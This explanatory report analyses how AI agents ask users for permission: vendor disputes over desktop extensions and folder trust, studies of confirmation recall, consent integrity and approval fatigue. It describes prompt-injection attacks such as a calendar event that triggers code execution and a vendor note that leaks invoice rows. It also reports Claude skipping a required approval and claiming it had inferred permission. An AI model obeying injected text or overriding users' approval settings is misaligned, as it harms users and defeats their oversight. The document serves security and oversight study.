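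Anthropic makes a similar distinction. According to its Chrome guidance, administrators of Team and Enterprise accounts can restrict the extension to approved sites or disable it for everyone. If an organization has enabled the settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, the extension is off by default. Once an owner turns it on, it can't open any site until the owner allows specific sites or changes the default. Anthropic also lets organizations send records of Cowork's activity to their security monitoring systems. Enterprise customers can have plugins scanned for malicious content at installation.

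The owner of a two-person firm may have a business account but no more expertise than someone at home. In larger organizations, though, the person who wants a new connector usually isn't the one who decides whether it is safe, and that separation is hard to reproduce with a help page.

### The desktop extensions dispute

In 2026, two security companies challenged Anthropic over what users had agreed to. The earlier dispute concerned Claude Desktop Extensions, tool servers that people can install with one click. They run on the user's computer with all the user's privileges and without a sandbox (an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach).

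LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* described how instructions in a calendar event could make Claude run an attacker's code. The user had connected Google Calendar and an extension that could run commands, and asked Claude only to check their latest events and "take care of it". LayerX, which sells browser security, counted 50 affected extensions and gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. It reported the flaw to Anthropic, which decided not to fix it.

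According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, Anthropic replied that the problem was outside its current threat model, the set of attacks it undertakes to defend against. It pointed out that the user must have deliberately installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts. It said people should be as careful with tool servers as with any other third-party software.

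A company spokesperson, Jennifer Martinez, made this argument more fully in CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026). She said users have full control over which servers they enable and what permissions those servers have, so "the security boundary is defined by the user's configuration choices" and by their system's existing security controls. She added that all language models are susceptible to prompt injection and that the industry is working on it.

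*Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability*, by Geordie AI, another security vendor, supports Anthropic's account of the facts. Claude Desktop can't run code when first installed, and the attack works only if the user has enabled and configured both the calendar and the tool that runs commands. LayerX says the attack works without a confirmation prompt, and doesn't mention the permission that Anthropic says the user must already have given.

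LayerX mainly argues that Claude should never pass text from a public-facing source, such as a calendar, to a tool that can run code unless the user has given explicit, informed consent at least once. It found no fixed safeguard that prevented this. Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher who reported the flaw, told CSO Online that he had also tried Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot, and that all of them ask for permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction. In Infosecurity Magazine, he called for a "shared responsibility" model that would make clear who is responsible for each layer of an AI tool's security.

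The outside experts whom CSO Online interviewed disagreed. Roy Ben Alta, who runs an AI company, said that nobody can "fix" an agent's ability to chain actions together because that is its purpose, and that the answer is to control how organizations deploy it. Rock Lambros, who runs a security firm, did not accept this defense, because Anthropic had already built a sandbox for its coding agent and then shipped Desktop Extensions without one. Steven Eric Fisher, a former head of cybersecurity at Walmart, partly blamed the lack of a common standard for what an AI agent may access. Several of the experts gave advice for companies' security departments, which is of little use to consumers.

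Anthropic's argument is strongest on individual permissions. Someone who lets a tool run commands without prompts has accepted that Claude will run commands they haven't seen. But they presumably expected Claude to choose those commands for their benefit, and weren't thinking that someone could influence the choice by sending them a calendar invitation. The comparison with third-party software is also weaker than it looks because, as in the Snyk case, neither tool had to be malicious, and a careful check of each could have found nothing wrong. Anthropic treats approval of each part as approval of the combination, which in effect leaves the user to make the composition claim.

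The current guidance has changed little of this. Anthropic still says desktop extensions run with the same permissions as any other program on the computer, and tells users to stick to verified extensions and evaluate the permissions each one requests. In one of Cowork's approval modes, Claude now checks each action before it runs, but the check skips connector tools the user has set to "Always allow", unless the connector marks them as destructive. If the same exemption applies to tools in desktop extensions, it would cover much the same choice that Anthropic cited in February.

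### What "trust this folder" covers

The other dispute was about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It raised a similar question about what a user's "yes" means, although the attack isn't prompt injection because it doesn't need to mislead the model. When a programmer opens a downloaded project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. The project can include its own tool servers and settings that approve them. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reported in May 2026 that these servers start as soon as the programmer answers yes, with the same access to the computer as the programmer.

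Anthropic declined this report as well. In its view, a user who accepts "Yes, I trust this folder" consents to the project's entire configuration, including its tool servers. In October 2025, it had fixed a flaw that let such servers start before the dialog appeared, because that broke the trust boundary, but it considers the boundary to be working as designed when a server starts after the user agrees.

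Adversa AI, a security company, objects that Claude Code's folder-trust dialog doesn't tell people what they are agreeing to, though the company doesn't dispute where Anthropic has drawn the line. Before version 2.1, the dialog warned that a project's tool servers could run code, and let the user trust the folder with those servers disabled. The newer version dropped both. The newer dialog mentions that Claude will be able to read, edit and execute files "here", but a tool server can also read files in other folders, including stored passwords and keys.

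Adversa also found Claude Code's warnings inconsistent. Claude Code displays a red warning, with exit as the default answer, when a project tries to let Claude's built-in tools run without asking. It shows no second warning when a project approves its own tool servers, which Adversa considers more dangerous. Anthropic answered that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that an extra layer of defense on one doesn't mean the other lacks a boundary.

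Adversa later tried the same thing in three competing tools. All of them started a project's servers once the user had trusted the folder, but their dialogs differed:

| Coding agent | Does the dialog mention tool servers? | Does it list them? | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI (GitHub) | No | No | Trust |

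Gemini's dialog lists the servers, so listing them is practical, and Anthropic's old dialog gave users more information than its current one. Adversa has the better argument on whether the current wording gives people enough information. SecurityWeek went further and called it debatable whether uninformed consent is legally consent at all. But Adversa presents no evidence that people who see a longer dialog make better decisions. A list of names may not help much, since an attacker can give a malicious server an innocent name.

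Organizations can avoid the problem by turning off automatic approval of project servers on all their programmers' computers. Alex Polyakov, Adversa's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security for its article *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that he hadn't often seen them do so. The basic arrangement appears to remain in place, as Anthropic's Claude Code documentation still refers to a "workspace trust step" for permission rules that come with a project. The users in this dispute were programmers, who are more likely than most people to know what a tool server can do. Someone who uses Cowork to organize photographs will probably understand less of what a similar dialog leaves out.

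### Whether the settings do what they appear to do

Even a well-informed user depends on the settings working as described. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested whether they do in five products: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode (which controls a remote browser) and Codex. They opened new accounts, gave the chatbots access to an experimental Gmail account, and gave the desktop agents access to a folder. They then requested suitable tasks under each available setting, revoked the access, and checked whether it was gone. They did most of the testing in late May and early June 2026.

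The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking even though "Needs approval" was selected. In the browser's log, the request was marked as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

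Michael and Roesner conclude that a model sometimes gave approval in the user's place without telling them. The log shows that Claude skipped the confirmation. The explanation is less certain, because it rests partly on Claude's account of its own behavior and the researchers couldn't see the company's code. A draft also does little harm until someone sends it. But users who chose "Needs approval" would naturally have expected to see every such action first, and they could be sure of preventing this one only by blocking the tool completely.

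The researchers couldn't find a way within Cowork to revoke its access to a folder. A new task started without the old permission, but earlier tasks stayed in the history and regained their access when reopened. As far as the researchers could tell, the only ways to revoke access permanently were to use the operating system's controls, where available, or to uninstall the app.

In chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval of every action that had a permission attached, and the researchers found no way to turn this off. Its agent mode had no permission settings, and it used Gmail through its remote browser without the approval that chat mode required for the same account. Codex had the clearest arrangement, with automatic review by a model as a visible setting that was off by default. Users could turn it on only for all tools at once.

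Michael and Roesner see a general tendency toward two extremes. Users either have to answer a stream of approval requests or hand the decisions to a model that they can't see into or control. The evidence covers only two companies, and the products have changed since:

- The finding about ChatGPT's chat mode is out of date. OpenAI now makes confirmations depend on the app's permissions and the context of the action, and users can choose to see fewer of them.
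- Agent mode now has a crude control, because OpenAI turns it off completely in Lockdown Mode.
- Since October 6, new Cowork tasks on personal plans have run in the cloud. Anthropic says that the system checks each local file they use against the user's permissions, and that they can reach only the folders a user has connected, except through computer use. With computer use, Claude can open, change or delete files elsewhere through the apps the user has approved. Tasks that began on the user's computer before that date keep running there, so the problem with old folder permissions may persist for them.
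- Anthropic now offers automatic approval in Cowork as a named mode, which answers part of the complaint about transparency. It is also the default in the Cowork side panel of the Chrome extension, so some users will have it without having chosen it.

Companies can't simply copy a better system from the research literature. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 designs for user-controlled permissions, mostly from academic papers. They looked for designs that asked little of the user, defined permissions in a mathematically precise way, and enforced them with predictable software instead of a model's judgment, but none did all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, which most of the commercial products did allow.

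Other problems appear in a wider range of products. In *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization*, a 2026 survey of 18 web agents that Michael and Roesner summarize, Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang found permissions that were too coarse and options for revoking access that were missing or deceptive. They also found that systems could grant broader access than users had agreed to in a dialog. This is more serious than a confusing menu, because even a user who reads everything carefully will have the wrong idea of what the agent can do.

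### Permissions that accumulate

Settings can also stop matching what a user would choose today. Wang and colleagues reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026, many of them coding agents. Sixteen let users limit what the agent could access, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 let users write rules for it. Many of those rules were plain-language instructions, which the agent interprets with the same model that a prompt injection can mislead.

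The researchers found that permissions tended to grow. Each click on "always allow" and each session-wide approval lets the agent do more without asking, and none of the products had a systematic way to reduce those permissions again. For example, someone using an agent to send invoices might click "Always allow" to avoid approving forty emails. That makes sense for the invoices, but if the rule is still there six months later, when the agent reads a stranger's message, the user has in effect already approved any email the message leads the agent to send, without knowing about it.

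Users can usually change the permissions they have granted, as Michael and Roesner found for most of the commercial agents they tested. But users have to remember to do it. They have an immediate reason to grant a permission, because the agent has stopped and is waiting for them, but nothing similar prompts them to remove one they no longer need.

Companies could make permissions expire, and at least one already does in some cases. In developer mode, OpenAI lets users save their approval of a tool for the current conversation. They have to approve the tool again if they start a new conversation or refresh the page.

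## What a confirmation must do to stop an injected action

Suppose the inbox agent has already taken the stranger's passage for part of its job and is about to send the tax return. A confirmation can still stop it, but only if three things happen. The agent has to ask before it sends, the dialog has to show truthfully what will happen, and the user has to refuse. The chance of all three is a product:

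P(stopped) = P(asks) × P(shows the truth, given that it asks) × P(refuses, given both)

A product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor, so a failure at any point defeats the rest. A careful user is no help if a standing permission lets the message go out unseen, and an accurate dialog is no help if the user clicks "Allow" without reading it. (The formula leaves out lucky refusals, such as a user who turns down a misleading request because they are busy.)

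### Whether the agent asks

When an agent uses a connector, the application can hold every call to the sending tool until the user approves or rejects it. This is harder when the agent works through a browser, because the application receives only clicks and keystrokes. The model has to recognize that the next click will, for example, place an order, and pause for the user's confirmation.

OpenAI trains its models to do this and reports the results in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. It measures *confirmation recall*, the percentage of the time that the agent asks before an action that calls for confirmation. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) reported recall of 91.0%, which OpenAI called an underestimate because the evaluation had wrongly marked many cases as failures. Among critical actions, recall was 100.0% for editing permissions and for completing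 financial transactions, and 99.9% for sending high-stakes communications. Emailing a tax return to a stranger would presumably count as high-stakes, so recall in the inbox example may be higher than 91%.

Recall measures whether the agent asks, not how well the user answers, so an agent whose user approved everything would get the same score. OpenAI also reported these figures under the heading "Agent makes a mistake", in a different part of the card from its prompt injection tests. OpenAI lists confirmations among its defenses against injection, but the injection results cover only whether the model ignored planted instructions, not how often a model that has followed one still stops to ask.

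That rate could well be lower. The attacker has just misled the model about what the user wants, and that same model decides whether to request confirmation, so it may treat the user as having already agreed. Michael and Roesner saw something similar with no attacker present, when Claude skipped a required approval and gave inferred permission as the reason. But a model well trained to request confirmation before sending any email might still do so under attack, and only a test under those conditions could settle the question.

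Recall has changed little from one card to the next:

| Model | Published | General recall | Financial transactions | High-stakes communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | 92% | – | – |
| Operator, o3 version | May 2025 | 94% | 100% | – |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% |

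The original figure comes from OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), which reports a test of OpenAI's first browser agent on 607 tasks in 20 categories. OpenAI (2025) reran that evaluation on the o3 version and got 94%. The ChatGPT agent card later gave both versions slightly lower scores, 90.8% and 92.1%, so differences of a point or two mean little. OpenAI introduced a new version of the evaluation with GPT-5.4, so the older rows aren't strictly comparable with the newer ones.

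With GPT-5.4, OpenAI also moved the rules about when to ask for confirmation into the system message. OpenAI can therefore tighten them quickly, but outside developers who build on the model can also write their own. The 93% that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore not hold in another company's product.

Resistance to the injections themselves has improved much more. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the share of indirect attacks that the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about one-eighteenth as many succeeded. Users of such a model will need confirmations less often, but those confirmations won't necessarily work any better.

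An agent doesn't ask for confirmation before any action covered by a standing permission. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and three said they read prompts carefully. The sample was very small and came from departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn. But if this behavior is common, many injected actions will trigger no confirmation dialog, regardless of the model's recall.

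OpenAI had another safeguard for sensitive sites, called Watch Mode. On an email site, for example, Operator paused if the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the task after coming back. ChatGPT agent launched with a similar rule. Once its visual browser was in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, Watch Mode stayed on for the rest of the task.

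Watch Mode requires the user to be present but not to approve any particular action. An action that needs confirmation waits until the user responds, whereas in Watch Mode it goes ahead even if the user is present but not paying attention. The user sees the actual web page rather than a summary, but has to spot an injected action and stop it in time, perhaps within a second or two. OpenAI's Operator card described confirmations and Watch Mode as "speed bumps" for attackers, and the update for the o3 version called a separate injection monitor the primary layer of defense.

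### Whether the dialog shows what will happen

The Operator card includes a screenshot of an injection that OpenAI counts as mitigated. The user had asked Operator to check their email, and one message contained an instruction to take a survey. Operator stopped and asked whether to go ahead, which counts as a success when measured by recall. But its question repeated the email's false premise that the user had requested the survey, and a user in a hurry might have believed it.

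Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, calls the missing property *consent integrity*. The idea comes from digital signatures, where what people see on the screen has to match what they sign, and from hardware wallets, which show a payment on a trusted display because the computer's own software might be compromised. For an agent, Weng sets four conditions:

- A trusted program outside the agent writes the description, and works from the action itself instead of the agent's account of it.
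- The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go or whether the action destroys anything.
- The agent can't alter the dialog or answer it.
- Only the exact action that the user approved can run.

Weng argues that current coding agents fail the first condition because the agent writes the summary that the user approves. An attacker who has misled the agent can therefore influence what the dialog shows.

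The second condition is hard to meet even without deception, because a command or a tool's name may not reveal its effect. If a dialog shows the command "python3 helper.py", the user learns that Python will run helper.py, but not what the code in that file will do. Similarly, a tool called "update document" might correct a typo or delete ten pages.

Adding the exact details to a confirmation doesn't always help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Planted instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the tool is allowed, and the file name looks ordinary. The dialog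 is accurate, but the user can't tell from it that the file contains the raw rows they said not to send.

The researchers tested how much the dialog matters by having 80 volunteers review agents' requests, half of which were harmful. Each volunteer used one of four dialogs and made 12 decisions.

| What the dialog showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
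|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The user would learn from the consequence statement for the invoices that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The user would still have to decide whether that breaks the original instruction.

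More information clearly went with fewer harmful approvals. The benefit of rearranging the same facts is less certain, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 20 points better to 4 points worse. Even with the best dialog, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. They would probably do worse at home, where an injected action might come once in thousands of requests instead of in half of them.

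The study also assumed that the consequence statements were correct. When Hossain and colleagues tested the software that would have to produce them, it detected 89.2% of 120 harmful actions and would have given users no warning about the rest.

Stopping every unclear action for confirmation can mean prompting the user very often. Weng built a prototype that marks a command as "uninspectable" and asks the user about it whenever it can't determine the command's effect. On 28,798 examples of ordinary commands from a community-written manual, the prototype marked 87.0% as uninspectable, mostly because the program involved wasn't on its list of trusted tools. A longer list would mean fewer prompts, but trusted tools can also do harm. On a separate collection of 1,330 ways to abuse common programs, the prototype let 10.0% pass without a prompt, all through tools on the list.

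A real agent repeatedly uses a few familiar commands, so it probably wouldn't trigger prompts 87% of the time. But a system that discloses what it can't explain still has to ask the user more often. Weng promises that the dialog will be faithful to the action, but not that the user will understand it.

### Whether the user refuses

Two controlled experiments on harmful actions produced very different refusal rates, 13.6% and 59.6%. With ChatGPT agent's recall of 91%, and on the generous assumption that every dialog is truthful, the formula gives:

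0.91 × 1 × 0.136 ≈ 0.12

0.91 × 1 × 0.596 ≈ 0.54

So the confirmation would stop about 12% of injected actions at the lower refusal rate and about 54% at the higher one. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real product, because they combine OpenAI's tests of an agent on ordinary tasks with refusal rates from two different groups of people who never used the agent in those tests. The factor OpenAI publishes figures for, how often the agent asks, has the least room to improve. If the agent always asked, the lower figure would rise only from 12% to 13.6%, whereas moving from the lower refusal rate to the higher one would more than quadruple it.

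The Operator card shows how easy it is to overlook the user's part. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors, five of them irreversible or possibly severe, such as an email to the wrong person. OpenAI states that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If the agent asks for confirmation 92% of the time, users must catch about 98% of the mistakes they are asked about to achieve that reduction (0.90 ÷ 0.92), which is optimistic even for ordinary mistakes that nobody has tried to disguise.

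*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues that having an agent ask users to confirm more actions can increase the risk, because each request uses up some of the attention they will need to catch the dangerous one.

Turan simulated a reviewer who judges the first *C* requests perfectly, then becomes less reliable by two percentage points with each request, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is certain to catch a dangerous action that is the tenth request, but has a 60% chance if it is the 45th and a 20% chance from the 65th onward. By the formula, an agent that asks 91% of the time but makes fewer than 25 requests would stop 91% of dangerous actions if its dialogs were truthful, while an agent that always asks but puts the dangerous action after 64 others would stop 20%.

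Turan then ran the model on 125 coding actions, many of them chosen to be hard to judge, with software that scored each action's risk and decided whether to ask. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy asked about 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones still went through. When the software asked about everything, 57% went through. Doubling the capacity to 50 reduced these shares to 22% under the safest policy and 39% when the software asked about everything.

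An attacker could exploit this by surrounding one harmful action with harmless ones. In the simulation, a policy that required confirmation for 88% of routine actions let the harmful one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a policy that required confirmation for 26% of routine actions, the harmful one never got through until there were around 100 harmless actions.

These results come from a simulation, and Turan acknowledges that they follow from assuming that reviewers tire in this way. The percentages depend on a made-up fatigue curve and a risk scorer that did badly on difficult cases. The model also leaves out rest breaks, and someone who answers five requests a day may never reach their capacity. But the general conclusion, that asking about the safest actions does more harm than good, requires only that attention declines with use and that some requests are much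 less likely than others to be dangerous.

The three factors in the formula therefore affect one another. A company can raise recall by asking about everything, but refusal may fall as a result. A fuller dialog can help people refuse the right things, but in Hossain and colleagues' study it also doubled the time per decision and increased reported workload. A high recall figure means little without a count of the unnecessary questions.

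### What a safety case would have to show

A developer who wants to count confirmations as a safeguard in a safety case needs evidence for all three factors from real use of the product.

To test whether the model asks when it should, the developer would plant instructions in test accounts, pick out the runs in which the model followed them, and measure recall, the share of those runs in which it still asked before the harmful action. The test accounts should have the standing permissions that real users have, including old permissions, because the developer can't claim that a confirmation protects against an action that a permission already covers. A dialog that the application enforces in code would need less testing than one that depends on the model's judgment, but the developer would still have to check that every route to the action passes through it.

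The developer would have to show that the dialog's description comes from the action itself, that the agent can't change it, and that nothing else can run on the same approval. The developer would also need to measure how often the dialog states the fact that makes an injected action harmful, including in cases like report.csv, where the harm depends on an earlier step.

Evidence on whether people will refuse an action has to come from observing people. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for banks to collect it. Under its draft framework, a bank can't claim that a person approves an agent's important actions just because the software requires approval. The logs have to show that reviewers take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject the agent's proposals. If the reviewers approve by reflex, the framework puts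 the agent in a more autonomous category, whatever its settings. The paper also suggests occasionally planting harmless but incorrect proposals, intercepting them before they run, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

A consumer company could do the same with users who agreed to take part, and its large number of users gives it an advantage over a bank. If 1,000 people each received one planted request over a month, the company could estimate the refusal rate to within about three percentage points. One request a month would hardly tire anyone or put them on guard. The planted requests would have to resemble injected actions and not just mistakes.

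Averages can still mislead, because attackers repeat what works. Suppose half of all attacks are crude, and the agent always asks about them and users refuse 90% of those requests. The other half are well disguised, so the agent asks about only 80% of them and users refuse 10% of those requests. With truthful dialogs, confirmations would stop 49% of attacks overall. Once attackers learned which kind succeeds more often, they would use only that kind, and confirmations would stop 8%. The safety case should therefore give the figure for the most successful attacks that testers could find.

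A developer that lacks evidence for any one of the three factors can't set a lower limit above zero on their product. It can still show the confirmation dialogs, but its safety case should assume that the dialogs stop no injected actions and argue that the agent is acceptably safe without them.

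## What records of real use show about approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in people's attention as they answer many approval requests. Researchers studied similar effects in web browsers and phones long before agents existed. Some of those studies have an advantage over the agent records because they show what people did when the danger was nearly always real.

### Browser warnings in ordinary use

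Security researchers used to assume that people ignore warnings, largely because participants in laboratory studies did. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) checked this assumption against ordinary browsing, using statistics from Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share them. The data covered 25.4 million warnings shown in 2013. The table gives the share that people clicked through, meaning they dismissed the warning and went on to the page.

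| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may be a fake that steals passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the browser can't confirm that the site is genuine) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most people did not click through. Two earlier laboratory studies of a similar Firefox SSL warning had found click-through rates of 55% to 80%. In one, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

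Users clicked through Chrome's SSL warning much more often than the others, and part of the reason may be that Chrome asked again on every visit, while Firefox remembered by default that someone had accepted a site. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a person who turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite its warning. Firefox would show this person two warnings and record a click-through rate of 50%, while Chrome would show ten and record 90% for the same behavior. Any agent with an "Always allow" button has this problem too, so approval rates from two products aren't comparable unless both treat saved permissions alike.

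False alarms probably also matter. Google's list of malware and phishing sites was almost always right, so leaving was nearly always the sensible response to those warnings. An SSL warning can mean someone is intercepting the connection, but often it only means the site's owner set up the server badly. People who click through several harmless warnings may reasonably expect the next one to be harmless.

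Chrome's SSL warning covered three main errors in a site's certificate, the file that proves its identity. The more common the error, the more often and the faster people dismissed it:

| Error | Share of SSL warnings | Clicked through | About half clicked through within |
|---|---|---|---|
| The browser doesn't trust the certificate's issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| The certificate names a different site | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
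| The certificate has expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

Akhawe and Felt take this as a sign of warning fatigue. Three kinds of error are too few to show that frequency was the cause, since the errors may also differ in how alarming they look. An expired certificate often appears on a site that worked before, which may surprise people into reading the warning.

### Android permissions

The evidence from phone permissions is less encouraging. In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and users could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users about this page and observed 25 others in person. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

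People tend to exaggerate their own caution, so the researchers also had the second group install a coupon app on their own phones, without revealing that the study was about security. Of the 24 people they could classify, four looked at the permissions, ten didn't look but knew about them, and ten had never noticed them. Three of the ten who knew about them said they used to look and had stopped. Another comment came from a woman who had once worried about apps that asked for her location, but so many asked that she gradually stopped minding. (About 90% of apps showed some permission warning at the time.)

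Reading the list didn't guarantee understanding it. Only eight of 302 survey respondents answered all three questions about the meaning of permissions correctly. One permission, listed under "Services that cost you money", let an app place phone calls. Thirty people answered that it allowed calls, and 27 thought it allowed charges to their credit card.

The page did help some people. A fifth of the people Felt and colleagues interviewed could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Six had learned about an app's permissions from reviews, which suggests that a careful minority can protect others. Reviews could also warn users about a connector or a tool server, but they can't help with a confirmation, because nobody else has seen that particular proposed action.

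### Which conditions agent dialogs share

The malware warnings that people heeded appeared infrequently. Chrome recorded about 6 million of them on 2.1 million browsers in just under five weeks, or roughly three for each browser that showed any. Each warning filled the page, described a danger and recommended leaving, and someone who followed that advice lost access to one website.

Confirmations have almost none of these features. Most are for harmless actions the user wants, and refusing one holds up the user's own task. They also usually don't describe a danger, and this is hard to change. When a browser detects an attack with certainty, it blocks the page without offering a choice. An application that detected an injected action could block it too, so the injected actions that reach the user tend to be the ones it missed.

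Confirmations are therefore more like Chrome's SSL warnings, which were often false alarms and came back on every visit. The page where a user approves a connector's access is closer to Android's permission list. Both appear once, describe access in broad categories, and interrupt someone who has already decided to install something.

How often an agent asks still makes a large difference. A person who confirms two orders a week from an agent may keep reading the confirmations for years. Nearly all the published records of agent approvals come from coding agents, which, according to Anthropic, ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day.

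### Approval rates in Claude Code

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its users, mostly programmers, for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gave a figure of 97%.

The share of refusals fell from 7% to 3% in about five months. Programmers may have become less attentive, but Claude may also have made fewer bad proposals, since Anthropic released better models in that time. The mix of users and prompts could also have changed, and Anthropic doesn't say what period or how many prompts either figure covers.

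Anthropic's best evidence that users approve commands reflexively is a comparison with plans, which Claude can present for approval before it starts work. Users rejected 39% of these plans, so they are evidently willing to refuse, and Anthropic concludes that they examine plans more closely than individual commands. That is plausible, because a plan is written in ordinary language and comes once, when the programmer is already thinking about the task. But programmers probably rejected many plans because they wanted a different solution, not because they had noticed a danger. People will reject more plans than commands for that reason alone, even if they read both with equal care.

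Plans also come too early to stop most prompt injections. In the inbox example, the plan would say that the agent will read the new messages and summarize them, which is what the user wants. The agent reads the stranger's instructions only after the user has approved the plan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that several developers also relied on the plan when they checked an agent's finished work. They assumed the agent had done what the plan described, which would be wrong after an injection.

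Anthropic had a reason to emphasize how badly the prompts worked. It published the 97% figure in its announcement that an automated check would replace most prompts by default.

### What an approval rate can't prove

Even a perfectly attentive user can have a high approval rate. Suppose one approval prompt in 1,000 is malicious. A user who refuses only the malicious prompts approves 99.9% of prompts, while a user who approves everything without reading approves 100%. Their approval rates differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, even though the first user stops every attack and the second stops none.

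More generally, let *m* be the share of prompts that are malicious, *d* the share of malicious prompts that people refuse, and *f* the share of harmless prompts that they refuse. Then:

approval rate = (1 − *m*)(1 − *f*) + *m*(1 − *d*)

A safety case depends on *d*, which Anthropic's 97% approval rate doesn't determine. At that rate, people refuse 30 of every 1,000 prompts. If *m* is one in 1,000 and people catch every attack, they refuse one attack and 29 harmless actions. If they catch none, they refuse 30 harmless actions. Between the two cases, *d* falls from 1 to 0, while *f* rises only from about 2.9% to 3.0%. A larger sample wouldn't help, because nobody knows which of the real prompts were malicious.

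The approval rate would be more informative if attacks were common. If one prompt in ten were malicious and people refused only 3% of all prompts, they would approve at least 70% of the attacks, however well they chose what to refuse. But attacks on ordinary users are presumably much rarer than that.

Measuring *d* directly requires knowing which prompts are harmful. Anthropic knew this in its experiment with 1,053 paid testers because it planted a dangerous command. Records of real use can still provide weaker evidence, such as how long people take to answer, whether they refuse risky actions more often than safe ones, and whether refusals become rarer over a long session. Akhawe and Felt had response times for browser warnings. Neither of Anthropic's posts gives any of these measures for real users.

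### Turning the prompts off

Settings show more clearly than approval rates that people want fewer prompts. Many of Claude Code's prompts concern the shell, a text interface through which an agent can run almost any program on the computer. Anthropic reports that:

- As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created a rule that allows some shell commands in advance.
- 62% of users had at some point used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
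- 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts.

Most of the allow-rules appear to have been very broad. Five percent of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules such as one allowing anything run with Python. Anthropic considers such rules practically equivalent to allowing every command, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. If both percentages refer to all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who had written a rule had one that let Claude do nearly anything. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

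If injected actions were spread evenly over sessions and a quarter of sessions had no prompts, even a perfect reviewer could stop at most 75% of those actions. The allow-rules would reduce that further. The 97% approval rate also excludes whatever these settings allowed without a prompt, so it covers only the prompts that remained after many users had silenced the ones they found most tiresome.

Some of these choices may be sensible. If a programmer runs an agent in a sandbox that contains nothing valuable, the prompts protect very little. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the sessions without prompts ran that way. The 62% figure also includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" once, perhaps for a harmless command. But *Options, Not Clicks* found that people also click "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts.

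People don't always accept the most permissive option. When Firefox users accepted a site with an SSL error in 2013, a box for remembering the exception permanently was ticked by default, but Akhawe and Felt found that people unticked it 21.3% of the time. An agent that made "allow once" the easier choice might therefore have fewer standing permissions, although it would also show more prompts.

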